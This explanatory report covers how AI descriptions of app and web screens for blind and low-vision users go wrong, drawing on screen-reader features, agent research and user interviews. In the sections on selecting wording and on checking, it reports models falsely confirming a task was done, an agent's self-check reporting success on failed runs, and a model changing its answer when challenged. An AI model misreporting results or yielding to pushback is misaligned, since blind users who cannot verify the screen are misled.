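# Errors in AI descriptions of screens for blind and low-vision users

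## How blind people read a screen, and where language models come in

A screen description is an AI model's account of what an app or web page shows. It may be a two-word label for one button or a summary of a whole page. Blind and low-vision people use these descriptions to learn what a page contains, what an unlabelled button does, or whether their last action worked. Some descriptions are wrong, and the person hearing them often has no independent way to check. The models fill gaps left by screen readers, the older technology for using a computer without sight, rather than replacing them. Those gaps explain much of why people want the descriptions and why errors in them are hard to catch.

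### From interface to speech

A screen reader is software that reads an interface aloud or sends it to a braille display, usually one element at a time. On Windows, the most common are JAWS, a commercial product from Freedom Scientific, and NVDA, a free one from NV Access. Microsoft includes Narrator with Windows, Apple includes VoiceOver with its phones and computers, and Google makes TalkBack for Android.

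Screen readers ordinarily work from the accessibility tree, a structured list of elements that browsers and apps expose, rather than from the picture on the display. Each entry has a role (button, link, heading, checkbox), normally a name ("Place order") and sometimes a state (ticked, expanded, unavailable). On the web, the browser builds the tree from the page's code. When the user presses Tab or an arrow key, or swipes on a phone, the screen reader moves to the next entry and reads out its parts, for example "Place order, button, unavailable".

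Screen readers differ in the details. JAWS announces a link as "Link" followed by its visible text, though users can switch to the link's title or tooltip, according to TPGi's *JAWS Inspect September 2025 Update* (2025). When a page loads, JAWS gives its title and the number of regions, headings and links, then stops. It used to go on to read the page from the top, but users found that less helpful on modern websites, according to Freedom Scientific's *Download the December Update of JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion 2026*. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, asked screen reader users what they do first to find something on a long page. In its *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 67.8% said they go through the headings and only 9.7% said they read through the page. Listeners hear the page as a sequence and have to piece together its layout from memory.

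All this depends on what the developer supplied. If a button shows a magnifying glass but has no name in the code, the screen reader can speak only its role, "button". The testing tool Accessibility Insights gives a subtler example, in which the description of a text box appears just above it, in a separate paragraph that the code does not connect to the box. A screen reader user who lands on the box learns only that it is a text box, while a sighted person can see what to type.

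A screen can also change without the screen reader announcing it. Suppose a shopper enters a discount code and presses "Apply", and the message "This code has expired" appears in red. The message is in the accessibility tree, but the shopper's position is still on the button. The screen reader speaks the message only if the developer has moved the user to it or has marked that part of the page as a "live region", a signal to announce whatever changes there. Otherwise the shopper hears nothing and cannot tell whether the code worked. Users can miss short pop-up messages even when the system announces them, because the messages disappear. Google's *What’s new with TalkBack 16.0* notes that this version gave braille readers commands for bringing back messages they had missed.

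### Why people turn to a model

Faults like these are common. Each year WebAIM runs an automated checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites. In 2026 it detected failures of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard, on 95.9% of them, up from 94.8% in 2025, according to the blog Accesibilidad en la Web. The average page had 56.1 detected errors, up from 51, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*. In *This, Still Not for Everyone*, the web developer Ott (2026) notes that 97.8% of pages failed in 2019 and that a statistician would probably treat the latest rise as normal variation.

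The 95.9% is a rough guide for blind users because the most common failure, low-contrast text, makes no difference to someone listening. The 2025 edition (WebAIM, 2025) gives more relevant figures: 55.5% of home pages had images without alternative text (the written description that a screen reader speaks in place of an image), 48.2% had form fields without labels, 45.4% had empty links and 29.6% had empty buttons. Gustafson, in *The WebAIM Million*, finds missing labels, empty buttons and missing alternative text still prominent in the 2026 results. Automated checkers also miss many problems, so a page with no detected errors may still be hard to use.

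Many people use models that can name the empty button. WebAIM's survey ran in July and August 2026 and received 1,780 valid responses. Asked how they commonly use AI to improve their online experience, 60.1% of respondents said they generate image descriptions, 40.6% get guidance in performing an online task, and 37.1% get summaries of web pages or documents. Only 8.2% chose none of the listed uses. WebAIM did not control the sample, which leans towards confident users, with 57.8% rating their screen reader skills as advanced. The categories are also broad. The 60.1% can include both people who have a model describe friends' holiday photos and people who have it identify the buttons in a payroll system.

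When WebAIM asked what would do more for web accessibility, 83.9% of respondents picked better websites over better assistive technology.

### What a vision-language model adds

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images, such as screenshots, as well as text. Because it can work from the picture, it can describe a button that the developer never named. Text recognition (OCR) also works from the picture, and NVDA has had it since 2017, according to NV Access' *In-Process 10th June 2026* (2026). But OCR returns only the words it finds, so it returns nothing for an icon without words.

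Screen readers had cruder image recognition some years before they gained vision-language models. Freedom Scientific's *Picture Smart AI*, a guide for JAWS users, compares old and new output for a presentation slide with a project timeline. The original 2019 feature returned the caption "timeline" and tags such as "display", "font" and "screenshot", while the new one listed all five milestones with their months. TalkBack improved similarly when it replaced its earlier captioning model, Garcon, with Gemini Nano, a model small enough to run on a phone. In announcing the switch, Google (2024) wrote that Garcon gave short, generic answers and could not pick out details such as landmarks or products.

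Users can also ask questions. In one of Freedom Scientific's examples, a user asks who on an organisation chart is marked as international. The model's answer is the vice president for transportation, a post missing from its first description of the chart.

The 2019 feature sorted its tags by certainty into those that "describe the photo" and those that "probably" or "possibly" do. The short descriptions that replaced them are written without any such qualifiers.

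### What to call the errors

Suppose an airline's payment page shows a total of $248, a "Pay now" button and a ticked box that adds travel insurance. If a description mentions a "Save for later" button, that is an invented detail, something that is not in the interface. If it gives the total as $284, that is a misstatement, a false statement about something that is there. Either error is a hallucination when it is stated as fact. A description can also be accurate but leave out the insurance box. That is an omission, a failure to include something the user needed, and here the user unknowingly pays for the insurance.

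Grounding means tying each statement to evidence in the interface. For example, the statement that the insurance box is ticked is grounded if it is based on the box's "checked" state in the accessibility tree or on the part of the screenshot that shows the tick.

Software makers use "hallucination" in much the same way. Jones (2024), in *Picture Smart Challenges*, an article on Freedom Scientific's website, uses it both for things the model describes that are not in the image and for things it misreads. Jones's example of the first is a beach photo in which the model describes seagulls that aren't there, because beach scenes in its training data often included birds.

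Sorting an error into one of these categories requires knowing what the original shows. Freedom Scientific's guide prints two AI descriptions of the same beach photo. In the short one, there are six friends, some of them singing and one playing the guitar. In the long one, which has several paragraphs on clothing and gestures, the friends are talking, and there is no guitar or singing. A blind reader of the guide cannot tell from the text whether the guitar was invented in the first description or left out of the second.

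### The features now in use

JAWS, the primary desktop screen reader of 55% of WebAIM's respondents, has three such features. One of them, Picture Smart AI, takes an image as its input. The user presses a keystroke to submit the whole screen, the current window or the selected control, and OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude describes it. The model can't describe anything the image cuts off, so JAWS alerts users when a browser window is not maximised and images may be clipped. Freedom Scientific replaced Google's Gemini with Claude in March 2024, reporting "significantly fewer hallucinations" but no figures. It offers both ChatGPT and Claude partly so that users can compare their answers and spot hallucinations. Jones warns that hallucinations may be "difficult or impossible" to detect without sight, and that nobody should rely on Picture Smart alone for critical matters such as medical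 information. Jones's examples are all photographs, though the feature also describes screens.

AI Labeler produces a short description of a single unlabelled element, such as one that JAWS would otherwise announce only as "button". Since July 2025, JAWS has saved that label and spoken it whenever the user meets the element again, according to Freedom Scientific's *Download the July Update of Fusion Suite 2025*. A support article titled *JAWS* cautions that the feature uses external AI services, which some workplaces block. The feature began as an opt-in trial. It is on by default in JAWS 2026, according to a translated copy of the release notes that a mailing-list member posted as *What's new in Jaws 2026, received 2025 10 17* (2025). Saving labels makes mistakes more serious, because JAWS repeats a wrong label on every visit until the user replaces it, whereas a wrong sentence in a page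 summary is spoken once. Some professionals also dislike guesswork because it can hide what a page really provides. Austin (2025), who works in accessibility, writes in *NVDA and accuracy on the web* that a screen reader's ability to guess at form labels is extremely helpful to users but unhelpful to people testing pages.

The third JAWS feature, Page Explorer, summarises a web page's layout, main content and important links, and suggests keystrokes for getting around. Freedom Scientific's *What's New in JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion 2026* does not specify what the model receives or how accurate the summaries are. Users can open links straight from the summary, which suggests that the model gets at least some of the page's code, since a screenshot does not normally contain link addresses. In May 2026, Freedom Scientific extended Page Explorer to home users with annual licences. A month later,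 the company presented all three features in *Use AI Features in JAWS, ZoomText, and Fusion* (2026), again without accuracy figures.

Microsoft has explained most fully how it tested its descriptions. Narrator can describe an image of either the focused item or the full screen. According to Microsoft's *Chapter 2*, a model on the device writes the description on some newer computers, the Copilot+ PCs, while on other computers Narrator sends the image to Microsoft. In 2026 Microsoft connected Narrator to its Copilot assistant on all Windows 11 devices, so users can write their own question about the image. Microsoft's *Complete guide to Narrator* says that Narrator shares the image only after the user asks for a description.

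Microsoft tested the on-device version on photographs, charts, graphs, screenshots and app interfaces. Human experts and language models judged the descriptions for accuracy, completeness, relevance and usefulness. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about rich image descriptions* describes this procedure but gives no scores. On the same page, Microsoft warns of errors in descriptions and in chart data, and tells people not to use the feature for medical images or for images in legal or financial documents. Microsoft last updated the page in June 2025, before the Copilot version, so the testing and warnings may not apply to that version.

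In TalkBack, "Describe image" describes the image under the user's finger, and "Describe screen" summarises everything on display. Users can ask follow-up questions about either with "Ask Gemini". Google does not specify in its release notes whether "Describe screen" uses a screenshot, the app's element data or both. According to Google's *What's new with TalkBack 16.1*, that version brought better answers and many more languages. Google warns in a single sentence of *Use image descriptions in TalkBack* that generative AI is experimental, "so some results may be inaccurate." On Pixel 9 and later phones, users can have TalkBack automatically describe every image or only the unlabelled ones, so they hear model-written text without asking for it each time.

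VoiceOver matters most on phones, where 72.2% of WebAIM's respondents commonly use it. In 2020, Apple added automatic image captions and recognition of unlabelled controls to VoiceOver. In May 2025, a former iPhone owner named Saqib commented under *Talkback 16 is roling out* (2025) on AppleVis, a forum for blind users of Apple products. Saqib reported moving to a Pixel phone because VoiceOver lacked descriptions like Google's. As a workaround, Saqib added, iPhone users could ask Siri to describe the screen, and Siri would have ChatGPT process the image. This is one user's account of VoiceOver at the time, and it includes no information about accuracy.

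NVDA's developers built a feature that captioned the focused image on the user's own computer (*Support image descriptions using local AI model*). In *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*, a developer wrote that the feature tended to hallucinate, especially on material other than photographs, which would include most of what is on a computer screen. To warn users, the developers had NVDA begin each description with "Could be" and tell users not to rely on the feature in high-stakes situations, but the developer acknowledged that this did not address the underlying problem. By February 2026 the feature was no longer in the test version because testers had reported quality problems, according to a reply to Shah (2026), in *Status of AI-powered image description feature*, on an NVDA mailing list.

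NV Access' *NVDA 2026.3 Released* (2026) lists faster performance and new touch gestures among the highlights of the October release, but no AI descriptions. The current version, 2026.3.2, patches security and compatibility problems, according to NV Access' *In-Process 4th December 2026* (2026). NVDA users who want a model's description can install add-ons by independent developers. The Japanese blogger naokiluca explains in *視覚障害者支援系機能全部盛りのNVDAアドオン* that one of them, Vision Assistant Pro, sends its requests to an outside service the user chooses, such as Google's Gemini, OpenAI or Mistral. Two people using the same screen reader and add-on may therefore hear different descriptions of the same screen.

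## How a screen description comes to contain errors

Errors can enter a screen description at any of five stages. Software captures the screen as a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both, then converts the capture into a form the model can process. The model chooses what to mention and puts it into words. A speech engine then reads the words aloud, often several seconds after the capture.

Most of the evidence on these errors comes from tests of agents, programs in which a model operates an app by itself. The tests use screens, not camera photos, and an agent has to read a screen before acting on it, so its mistakes show a good deal about how models read interfaces. But agents also fail in ways that would not affect a description, such as clicking slightly to one side of the right button.

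### Capturing the screen

The accessibility tree does not always match the picture on the display. A tree can list elements that are hidden or off screen, such as the contents of a closed menu. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Guijia Zhang, Yuxun Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one collection of Android screens, 10.6% of the entries had no valid match on the display, and 37.4% of the screens had at least one such entry. The collection dates from 2017, so rates for current apps may differ.

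An entry of this kind can lead a model to describe something that isn't on the screen. Guijia Zhang and colleagues tested four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 114 elements that two human checkers agreed were absent from the screenshot. Each model received the screenshot along with a tree that listed the missing element. Three of the models answered that the element was visible in 75% to 99% of cases, and the fourth, Qwen3-VL-30B, did so in 19%. Even when the three models had correctly answered "absent" from the screenshot alone, adding the tree changed their answer to "visible" 63% to 98% of the time, so failure to read the screenshot does not explain the result.

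Timing causes a different mismatch. If the software reads the tree first and takes the screenshot a moment later, a clock, share price or counter may change in between. The researchers collected 42 such cases from 11 live websites, without editing anything. Given both captures, the same four models reported the outdated value from the page's code in 38% to 88% of cases. These percentages are rough because there were so few cases.

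### Shrinking the picture

Models often receive a smaller picture than the one on the display. *GUI-PRIMITIVES* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) notes that AI companies shrink large screenshots without telling the user. For the models tested in the paper, Anthropic limited the longer side to 1,568 pixels and OpenAI to about 1,024. On a 4K display, which is 3,840 pixels wide, letters 20 pixels tall would shrink to about 8 pixels under Anthropic's limit and 5 under OpenAI's. At those sizes, a 3 and an 8 can look the same, and a greyed-out button can look like an ordinary one. Companies change these limits, so newer models may receive more detail.

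A model can still produce an answer when the details of a screenshot are gone. Jahin and Parvez asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to click on particular elements. It hit 22.0% of them with the original screenshots, 16.7% with heavily blurred ones, and 6.5% with a blank image. They suggest that the model relied more on layout than on reading the text, but caution that the blur test cannot settle this. Relying on layout would be a problem for a description because the layout of a payment page shows roughly where the total is, but not how much it is.

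The main experiment tested whether models understand words for position. Its 994 items come in pairs that share a screenshot. One item might ask for the button to the left of "Save" and the other for the button to the right. Other pairs cover above and below, inside and outside a panel, same row or column, nearest and farthest, order in a list, and whether something is visible or covered. The model answers with the coordinates of a click.

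Jahin and Parvez tested 19 models, running the commercial ones in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest at 31.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 26.5%. On a subset of 185 items that people had checked, Opus 4.7 scored 32.4%. Human annotators picked the right element on 96.9% of these items, but their task was easier because they chose between only two candidates. Most of the screenshots were artificial. On the 290 items from real desktop software, every model scored close to zero.

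These scores are weaker evidence about descriptions than they seem, because the models mostly understood the words but failed at element location, finding where on the screen the element was. Depending on the kind of item, 60% to 92% of the clicks landed on neither of the two candidates. When a click landed on one of them, it was the right one 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and list order. When the researchers marked the two candidates with numbers and asked for a number instead of coordinates, GPT-5's score rose from 30% to 87%, but Opus 4.7's rose only from 31% to 40%, which could be chance. *AutoGUI-v2* (2026) reports a similar result from 30 failures inspected by hand, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify the right element in its written reasoning but could not give the right coordinates.

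A description does not need coordinates, so a model that cannot click on a button may still describe it correctly as the one next to "Save". More worryingly, the models did no better than guessing when judging whether an element was inside a panel or whether something was covering it, choosing the right candidate only about 55% of the time for each. Both relations matter to someone who needs to know whether a pop-up is in the way, but the researchers tested them only on artificial screens.

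### Text, screenshots or both

A developer can avoid the shrinking problem by giving the model text from the tree instead of a picture. Shiquan Zhang, Tianyi Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the benefits and drawbacks of this approach in *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* They wrote 75 everyday tasks for 25 Android apps, such as setting a timer or finding a route on a map, and had an agent attempt them with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini. Each model tried each task once with text from the tree alone and once with the same text plus a screenshot, for a total of 300 runs. They did not test screenshots alone because the agent software did not support it.

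With the screenshot added, GPT-4o completed 24 tasks instead of 20, and o4-mini completed 25 instead of 22. With one run per task, differences this small could be chance. The screenshot made each successful run about 25 times as expensive, and the researchers point out that screenshots can expose private messages and other sensitive information.

One reason for failure was that the software could not get the app's full interface from Android. This happened in about a third of the runs, such as when the agent tried to create a Reddit post or view an Instagram post. The rate may partly reflect the test set-up, an emulator running Android 11. The team had first tried a newer version but could not get detailed interface trees from most system apps.

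A screenshot could not make these runs succeed, because the agent could act only on elements listed in the tree. Shiquan Zhang and colleagues saw several cases in which the model identified the right next step from the screenshot but had no matching element to press. Someone who only wants to know what is on the screen does not need a matching element, so the success rates probably understate how much a screenshot can add to a description.

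The screenshots showed details that the text lacked, such as how far the user had got in a book in Google Play Books and the red button for hanging up a call. In a Chrome search, the text included only the title of an AI-written summary, while the screenshot showed the summary itself. A model given only the text would have to leave these details out or guess.

In other runs the model had the information it needed and still chose wrongly, for example by confusing the last-name and phone-number fields of a new contact. GPT-4o made such errors in 10 text-only runs and 7 runs with screenshots, and o4-mini made them in 7 and 3.

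A model that receives both a screenshot and the page's code can make errors when the two disagree. Guijia Zhang and colleagues replaced one piece of text in the code of each of 120 real web pages with other wording from the same page, and left the screenshots unchanged. In one case the screenshot showed "Reservations" and the code contained "Budget Truck". From the screenshot alone, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 read 93% of the items correctly. When it also had the altered code, it gave the false wording for 51% of the items it had read correctly before. The six other models did this for 30% to 75%. Two people who received the same screenshots and code, on a sample that also included other kinds of items, accepted the false wording only 3% of the time.

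Telling gpt-5.4 that the screenshot was the authoritative source cut its error rate on those items from 51% to 5%. But this instruction would be a poor general rule, because the tree is sometimes the better source. In a separate test, the researchers blurred the relevant part of the screenshot and left the code accurate. Two models were right 54% and 59% of the time without the code, little better than guessing, and 95% and 100% of the time with it.

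How often a model makes errors also depends on how the code differs from the visible text. Many websites give a control a hidden label that describes it in different words from the visible text. The researchers tested four open models on such labels, and the models repeated the hidden wording instead of the visible text in at most 8% of cases. They made errors far more often when the code held an old value of the same item, such as the previous price.

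### Reading switches, checkboxes and disabled buttons

A screen may show that a switch is on by the position of a small circle, and a disabled button may differ from a working one only in its shade of grey. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents' failures, calls mistakes about such details "visual state misunderstanding". In one example, a model describes an image as selected when the screenshot shows that a text placeholder is selected.

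Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of how well models read these states in *GUI Knowledge Bench*. They marked an element in a screenshot and asked a multiple-choice question about it, such as whether a button was enabled or a switch was on. OpenAI's o3 answered 83% of the state questions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81%, GPT-5-Chat 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 75%. The main results combine all kinds of state and give no separate figure for disabled buttons. The test was easier in one respect than describing a whole screen, where a model has to find the element without being directed to it.

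All of those models date from 2025. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) reports that GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, a model released in February 2026, scored 75.5% on the whole benchmark, compared with 73.3% for o3. The whole benchmark also includes questions on other subjects, such as how to carry out a task.

In *See, Think, Act*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied switches and checkboxes on phones. In half of their 8,184 test items, the control was already in the requested state, for example when the instruction was "turn on notifications" and notifications were already on. The right response was to do nothing. GPT-5 clicked anyway in 36% of these cases, GPT-4o in 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 60%. Each model made the opposite mistake, declaring the job done when the control still needed changing, in less than 3% of cases.

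GPT-5 clicked needlessly in 36% of cases, but not all of these errors came from misreading a switch. Some came from the test itself. Two other models had labelled the controls as on or off, and when the researchers checked 200 labels by hand, 91% were right. The models also tended to click largely regardless of what they could see. When Wu and colleagues told six open models the correct state, the needless click rate of the largest, Qwen-2-VL-72B, fell from 21% to 8%, but that of OS-Atlas-7B fell only from 64% to 62%. Asking GPT-5 to pay attention to the control's state cut its rate from 36% to 15%, which suggests that it could often read the state but did not use it.

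Other research confirms that tests of how well a model operates a screen are a poor guide to how well it reads one. *See, Plan, Snap* (2026) used Scratch, a programming language in which users drag blocks together. GPT-5 correctly answered 90.5% of questions about Scratch screenshots, including 98.4% of those about the values in fields, but succeeded at only 23.3% of single drags. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models could set controls such as sliders and date pickers to an exact state. The best model succeeded in 22.8% of cases on average, but a model could read a slider perfectly and still fail by picking the wrong point on the screen.

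Models also misread checkboxes on paper forms and in PDFs. *Unchecked and Overlooked* (Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann, 2025) tested them with 579 questions about 88 documents. The best model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, scored 83.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 66.7, compared with 97.5 for people. The test covered documents rather than app screens, and the models are now old, but the same mistakes could easily occur in an app. One form asked whether additional tasking was required, and GPT-4o and Gemini both answered "Yes" although the box ticked was "No". On another, GPT-4o matched a tick to the wrong label and reported a bachelor's degree instead of a master's. In some cases models listed every option on the form, ticked or not.

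The tree can settle such questions if the developer has supplied the control's state. Otherwise the model has only the picture to go on.

### Selecting and wording

Even a model that has read the screen correctly must select what to mention, because a short answer leaves most things out. A request to describe a screen does not specify what the user most needs to know.

*Native Speakers* (Lamb, 2026) describes a blind developer who built an accessibility tool entirely with AI-assisted coding, with feedback from the AI at every step. When he demonstrated the tool for GitHub, a sighted colleague told him that the bottom half of the letters was cut off on the screen, which the AI had never mentioned. Lamb, a software architect who works with the American Council of the Blind, calls this an omission, not a hallucination.

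Lamb writes that the AI had access to the visual information all along, but he is reporting second-hand and does not identify the AI or what it received at each step. If the AI had a screenshot, it either missed the fault or did not mention it. If it was working from the code or the accessibility tree, the words would have been complete there, and the description would have omitted the fault because the capture did not include it. In either case, the developer had no reason to ask whether any letters were cut off.

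Models also fill gaps with assumptions about how interfaces usually work. Shi and colleagues showed several models a Safari window in which a "What's New" panel lay over a grid of icons, and asked whether the panel blocked the icons. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro both incorrectly answered that it did. According to Gemini's answer, "standard user interface design" disables whatever is behind this type of pop-up. That is often true, but not of this window. A blind user who heard this answer might spend time unnecessarily looking for a way to close the panel.

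A question can suggest the wrong answer. In another test, the same researchers showed models a series of screenshots and asked whether someone had completed the task of removing the Freeform app from the Dock, the row of app icons on a Mac. The person had removed a different app. All three models, o3, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered yes, and two described Freeform as gone from the Dock. Blind users ask this kind of question when they want to know whether an action worked. Shiquan Zhang and colleagues had the same problem in their experiment. Their agent's check on whether it had completed the task sometimes reported success when the agent had failed or had done only part of the job, so they had to check the results by hand.

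Wording can introduce an error even after the model has identified the right element. For example, a description might call a photo app's "Remove from album" button "the delete button". The difference matters to someone deciding whether to press it, because removing a photo from an album leaves it in the library, while deleting it may not. Shortening "Save and submit" to "Save" is just as risky.

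The risk of error is greatest for icons that have no text, because the model has to supply all the wording itself. In *AutoGUI-v2*, one model failed to distinguish between the alignment buttons in a spreadsheet program, which sit side by side and differ only in how a few short lines are arranged. Calling every one of them "alignment button" would be accurate but not very helpful, and calling the right-align button "align left" would be wrong.

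### Speaking after a delay

A description applies to the screen at the moment of capture, but the user hears it later. In the successful runs of the smartphone study by Shiquan Zhang and colleagues, average waits for the model work out to between 11 and 19 seconds per step. Each step could involve more than one request to the model, so a single description should normally arrive sooner. A 150-word summary then takes about a minute to hear at an ordinary speaking rate, though many screen reader users listen much faster.

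After the screenshot is taken, a booking site may sell the last seat or a bank may log the user out, so a description that was true of the screenshot becomes false of the current screen. The order of the sentences also matters, because a user who stops the speech after the first few will miss an error message mentioned last.

Saved labels, such as those JAWS keeps for unlabelled buttons, can go out of date in the same way. In a music player, one button often switches between "Play" and "Pause". If the model labelled it while the music was stopped, and JAWS treats it as the same element once the music starts, the user hears "Play" for a button that now pauses.

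### A worked example

The following screen and description are invented. A bank's transfer screen shows ten facts:

- The payee is J. Morris.
- The amount is $250.
- The payee's account number ends in 4417.
- The fee is $2.50.
- The money will arrive on 9 December.
- A switch labelled "monthly" is on.
- The Confirm button is disabled.
- An error message says there is a problem with the security code.
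- The field for the security code is empty.
- There is a Cancel button.

The user asks what is on the screen and hears: "You are sending $250 to J. Morris, account ending 4417. The fee is $2.50 and the money will arrive on 9 December. This is a one-off payment. Press Confirm to send it, or use the Edit button to make changes."

The first five facts are right. The rest of the description contains three hallucinations and three omissions.

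| On the screen | In the description | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| "Monthly" switch on | A one-off payment | Misstatement |
| Confirm button disabled | "Press Confirm to send it" | Misstatement |
| No Edit button | An Edit button | Invented detail |
| Security-code error message | Not mentioned | Omission |
| Empty security-code field | Not mentioned | Omission |
| Cancel button | Not mentioned | Omission |

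"Press Confirm" counts as a misstatement, even though it is an instruction, because it implies that the button works. Leaving out Cancel is the least serious omission, though a person about to send money needs to know how to back out.

The most likely cause of the "one-off" error is that the model misread the switch, or could not make it out and defaulted to the more common kind of payment. If the model was given the accessibility tree, the developer may have left out the switch's state.

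The AI probably added the Edit button because many screens for reviewing a payment have one. The button could also be a hidden entry in the accessibility tree, left over from the previous step of the transfer.

The error message, the empty field and the disabled button all appear because the bank will not accept the payment without a code. If the model had detected the message, it would probably have told the user to enter the code instead of pressing Confirm. The model may have missed the message because the small red text became unreadable when the software shrank the screenshot. Or the software may have captured the screen before the bank rejected the code. There may have been no error message yet, and Confirm may have been working, so "Press Confirm" would have been correct when the model wrote it.

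The model most likely read the Cancel button correctly but left it out, perhaps to keep the answer short.

To find out which of these explanations is right, a developer would need the exact screenshot and tree that the model received, and the time of each capture.

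## What blind users can check, and the harm when they cannot

A developer with the screenshot and the accessibility tree can work out where a description went wrong, but the customer at the bank's transfer screen has only the description and a screen reader. The customer can still make several checks without sight, each of which would catch some of the six errors in that example and miss others.

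Most of the evidence on how people check AI descriptions comes from interviews, and most of it concerns phone apps that describe camera photos. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in the United States who used such apps daily or weekly. The interviews took place in September and October 2023. Beforehand, each participant sent in one app answer they trusted, one they were unsure of and one they doubted. All 26 used Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for reading text and describing scenes. Only seven used Be My AI, in which an OpenAI model describes a photo and answers questions about it, so many of the participants' accounts concern older software.

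*Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) covers screens more directly. The team interviewed 20 blind screen reader users between April and September 2024, some of whom had models describe screenshots, web pages, data tables and slides. The team also studied logs that one of its members, who is blind, kept of his own use of models.

### Reading through the page and searching it

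The most direct check is to go through the screen with the screen reader. If the bank's developer has labelled everything properly, the customer will hear that "monthly" is on, that Confirm is unavailable, and that there is a Cancel button but no Edit button. This is one of the few checks that reveal omissions, because the customer hears what the description left out. However, it takes the time that the description was supposed to save.

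Five of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed had ChatGPT or Gemini outline a document before they read it. One said he learned from the outline how many main points to expect, but he always read the article afterwards "because I don't totally believe it." A mistake in the outline does him little harm, because he can correct it when he reads the article.

That works because his screen reader can read the article. Users often ask a model because the screen reader can't read something. If the developer has left out the state of the "monthly" switch, the customer will hear "monthly" but not whether the switch is on, so nothing will contradict the claim that this is a one-off payment. The screen reader can even confirm a mistake. A leftover Edit button in the accessibility tree could mislead the model, and the customer would then find the same button when checking with the screen reader.

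Searching is quicker, and both browsers and screen readers have a find command. Someone who is told about an Edit button can search the page for "edit". If nothing comes up, the model may have invented the button, but it may also have reworded a label or read the word from a picture. A match is weaker evidence. Finding "250" shows that the number is on the page, but it could be the daily limit rather than the amount of the transfer. Searching is also poor at finding omissions, because the user has to know what to look for. Someone who has just been told that a payment is a one-off has little reason to search for "monthly".

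Blind users can check an AI's answers more easily when they have access to the evidence, as a study of maps shows. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (Liu, Dua and colleagues, 2026) presents TouchingSpace, which turns a laptop's trackpad into a map. The trackpad vibrates when the user's finger reaches a place, and a model answers spoken questions. Fourteen blind and low-vision people tried it. When the model answered that one place was north-east of another, they could check by moving a finger there. When it described what a place offered, they had to phone, consult another source or rely on what they already knew. The model did not mark which of its answers they could check by touch. On a computer screen, users can similarly check a description against what the accessibility tree contains, but not against what appears only in the image.

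### Acting and seeing what happens

One person told Alharbi and colleagues about using Be My AI to read the extension number on a work phone, so that family could call it in an emergency. The person dialled the number to check it and reached the school counsellor's line. This was a good test because the result came from the telephone system and did not depend on the model.

The same approach works for many unlabelled buttons. If a model calls a button "search", the user can press it and hear whether a search box opens. Pressing a button can also reveal that a model was wrong to say it works, since the bank's disabled Confirm button would do nothing. But if that button has started working since the model described it, pressing it starts the monthly payments. This check therefore suits actions that the user can easily undo.

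The user also needs a way to learn the result without relying on the same model. The blind researcher on Tang and colleagues' team switched the buttons on a radiator panel on and off and asked Be My AI about the panel several times to see whether it noticed the changes. He learned that many of the details were wrong only when he asked his partner. For example, Be My AI had said that the power button was green when it had no light. Anyone who flips a switch on a screen and then asks the model whether the switch is on takes the same risk. In the Dock test described earlier, three models confirmed that an app had been removed when it was still there.

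### Asking again

*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with six people, the first in a continuing study. These users liked being able to question an answer. One described asking "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and getting an apology and a new answer, maroon. The user has no way of knowing whether maroon is right, and a model that changes its answer when challenged may have been correct the first time. Other models keep their answer when challenged. One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed asked Be My AI whether the "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, and it went on calling it a hiking pole.

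Another person Sakib and colleagues interviewed takes three or four photos from different angles and trusts the answer if it is "bottle" three times. Repetition is less useful on a screen, because a second screenshot of an unchanged screen is practically the same picture. A model that misread a small switch once may well misread it again. Capturing only the switch should help more, because the software is then less likely to shrink the image.

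Repeated questions also mean more listening. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how much control blind people have over such conversations. In a lab session, eleven participants learned ways to steer Be My AI, such as asking for less detail or explaining what they were trying to do. They then used it in daily life for ten days and discussed the results in an interview. In the 363 exchanges they submitted from that period, the median user input was 10 words and the median response was 160. Participants mostly asked plain questions rather than using the steering techniques, which some found unnatural.

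In 286 of these exchanges, participants said they got what they needed, typically after two rounds. Because participants judged this themselves, some of these exchanges could contain errors that nobody noticed. Another 24 exchanges were long struggles, with a median of 10.5 rounds and mixed results. People tended to keep going when the model sounded encouraging. One participant found the ranch dressing in her fridge after ten rounds.

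### Trying another tool

Comparing two tools can reveal an error without revealing the correct answer. One of Alharbi and colleagues' interviewees photographed a room, got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and wondered whether the object was either. Different descriptions may also both be correct. JAWS's Picture Smart AI gave one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees a more general description from Claude and a more detailed one from ChatGPT. Even matching descriptions may be wrong, because models can make the same mistake. Two leading models incorrectly described the panel in the Safari window discussed earlier as blocking the icons behind it.

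A second tool is more useful for checking an AI description if it works differently from the first. One person Sakib and colleagues interviewed scans the barcode on a can, then sees whether the AI's description matches. For screens, the closest equivalent to a barcode is a label or value in the accessibility tree. If that is missing, users can at least check the words with text recognition.

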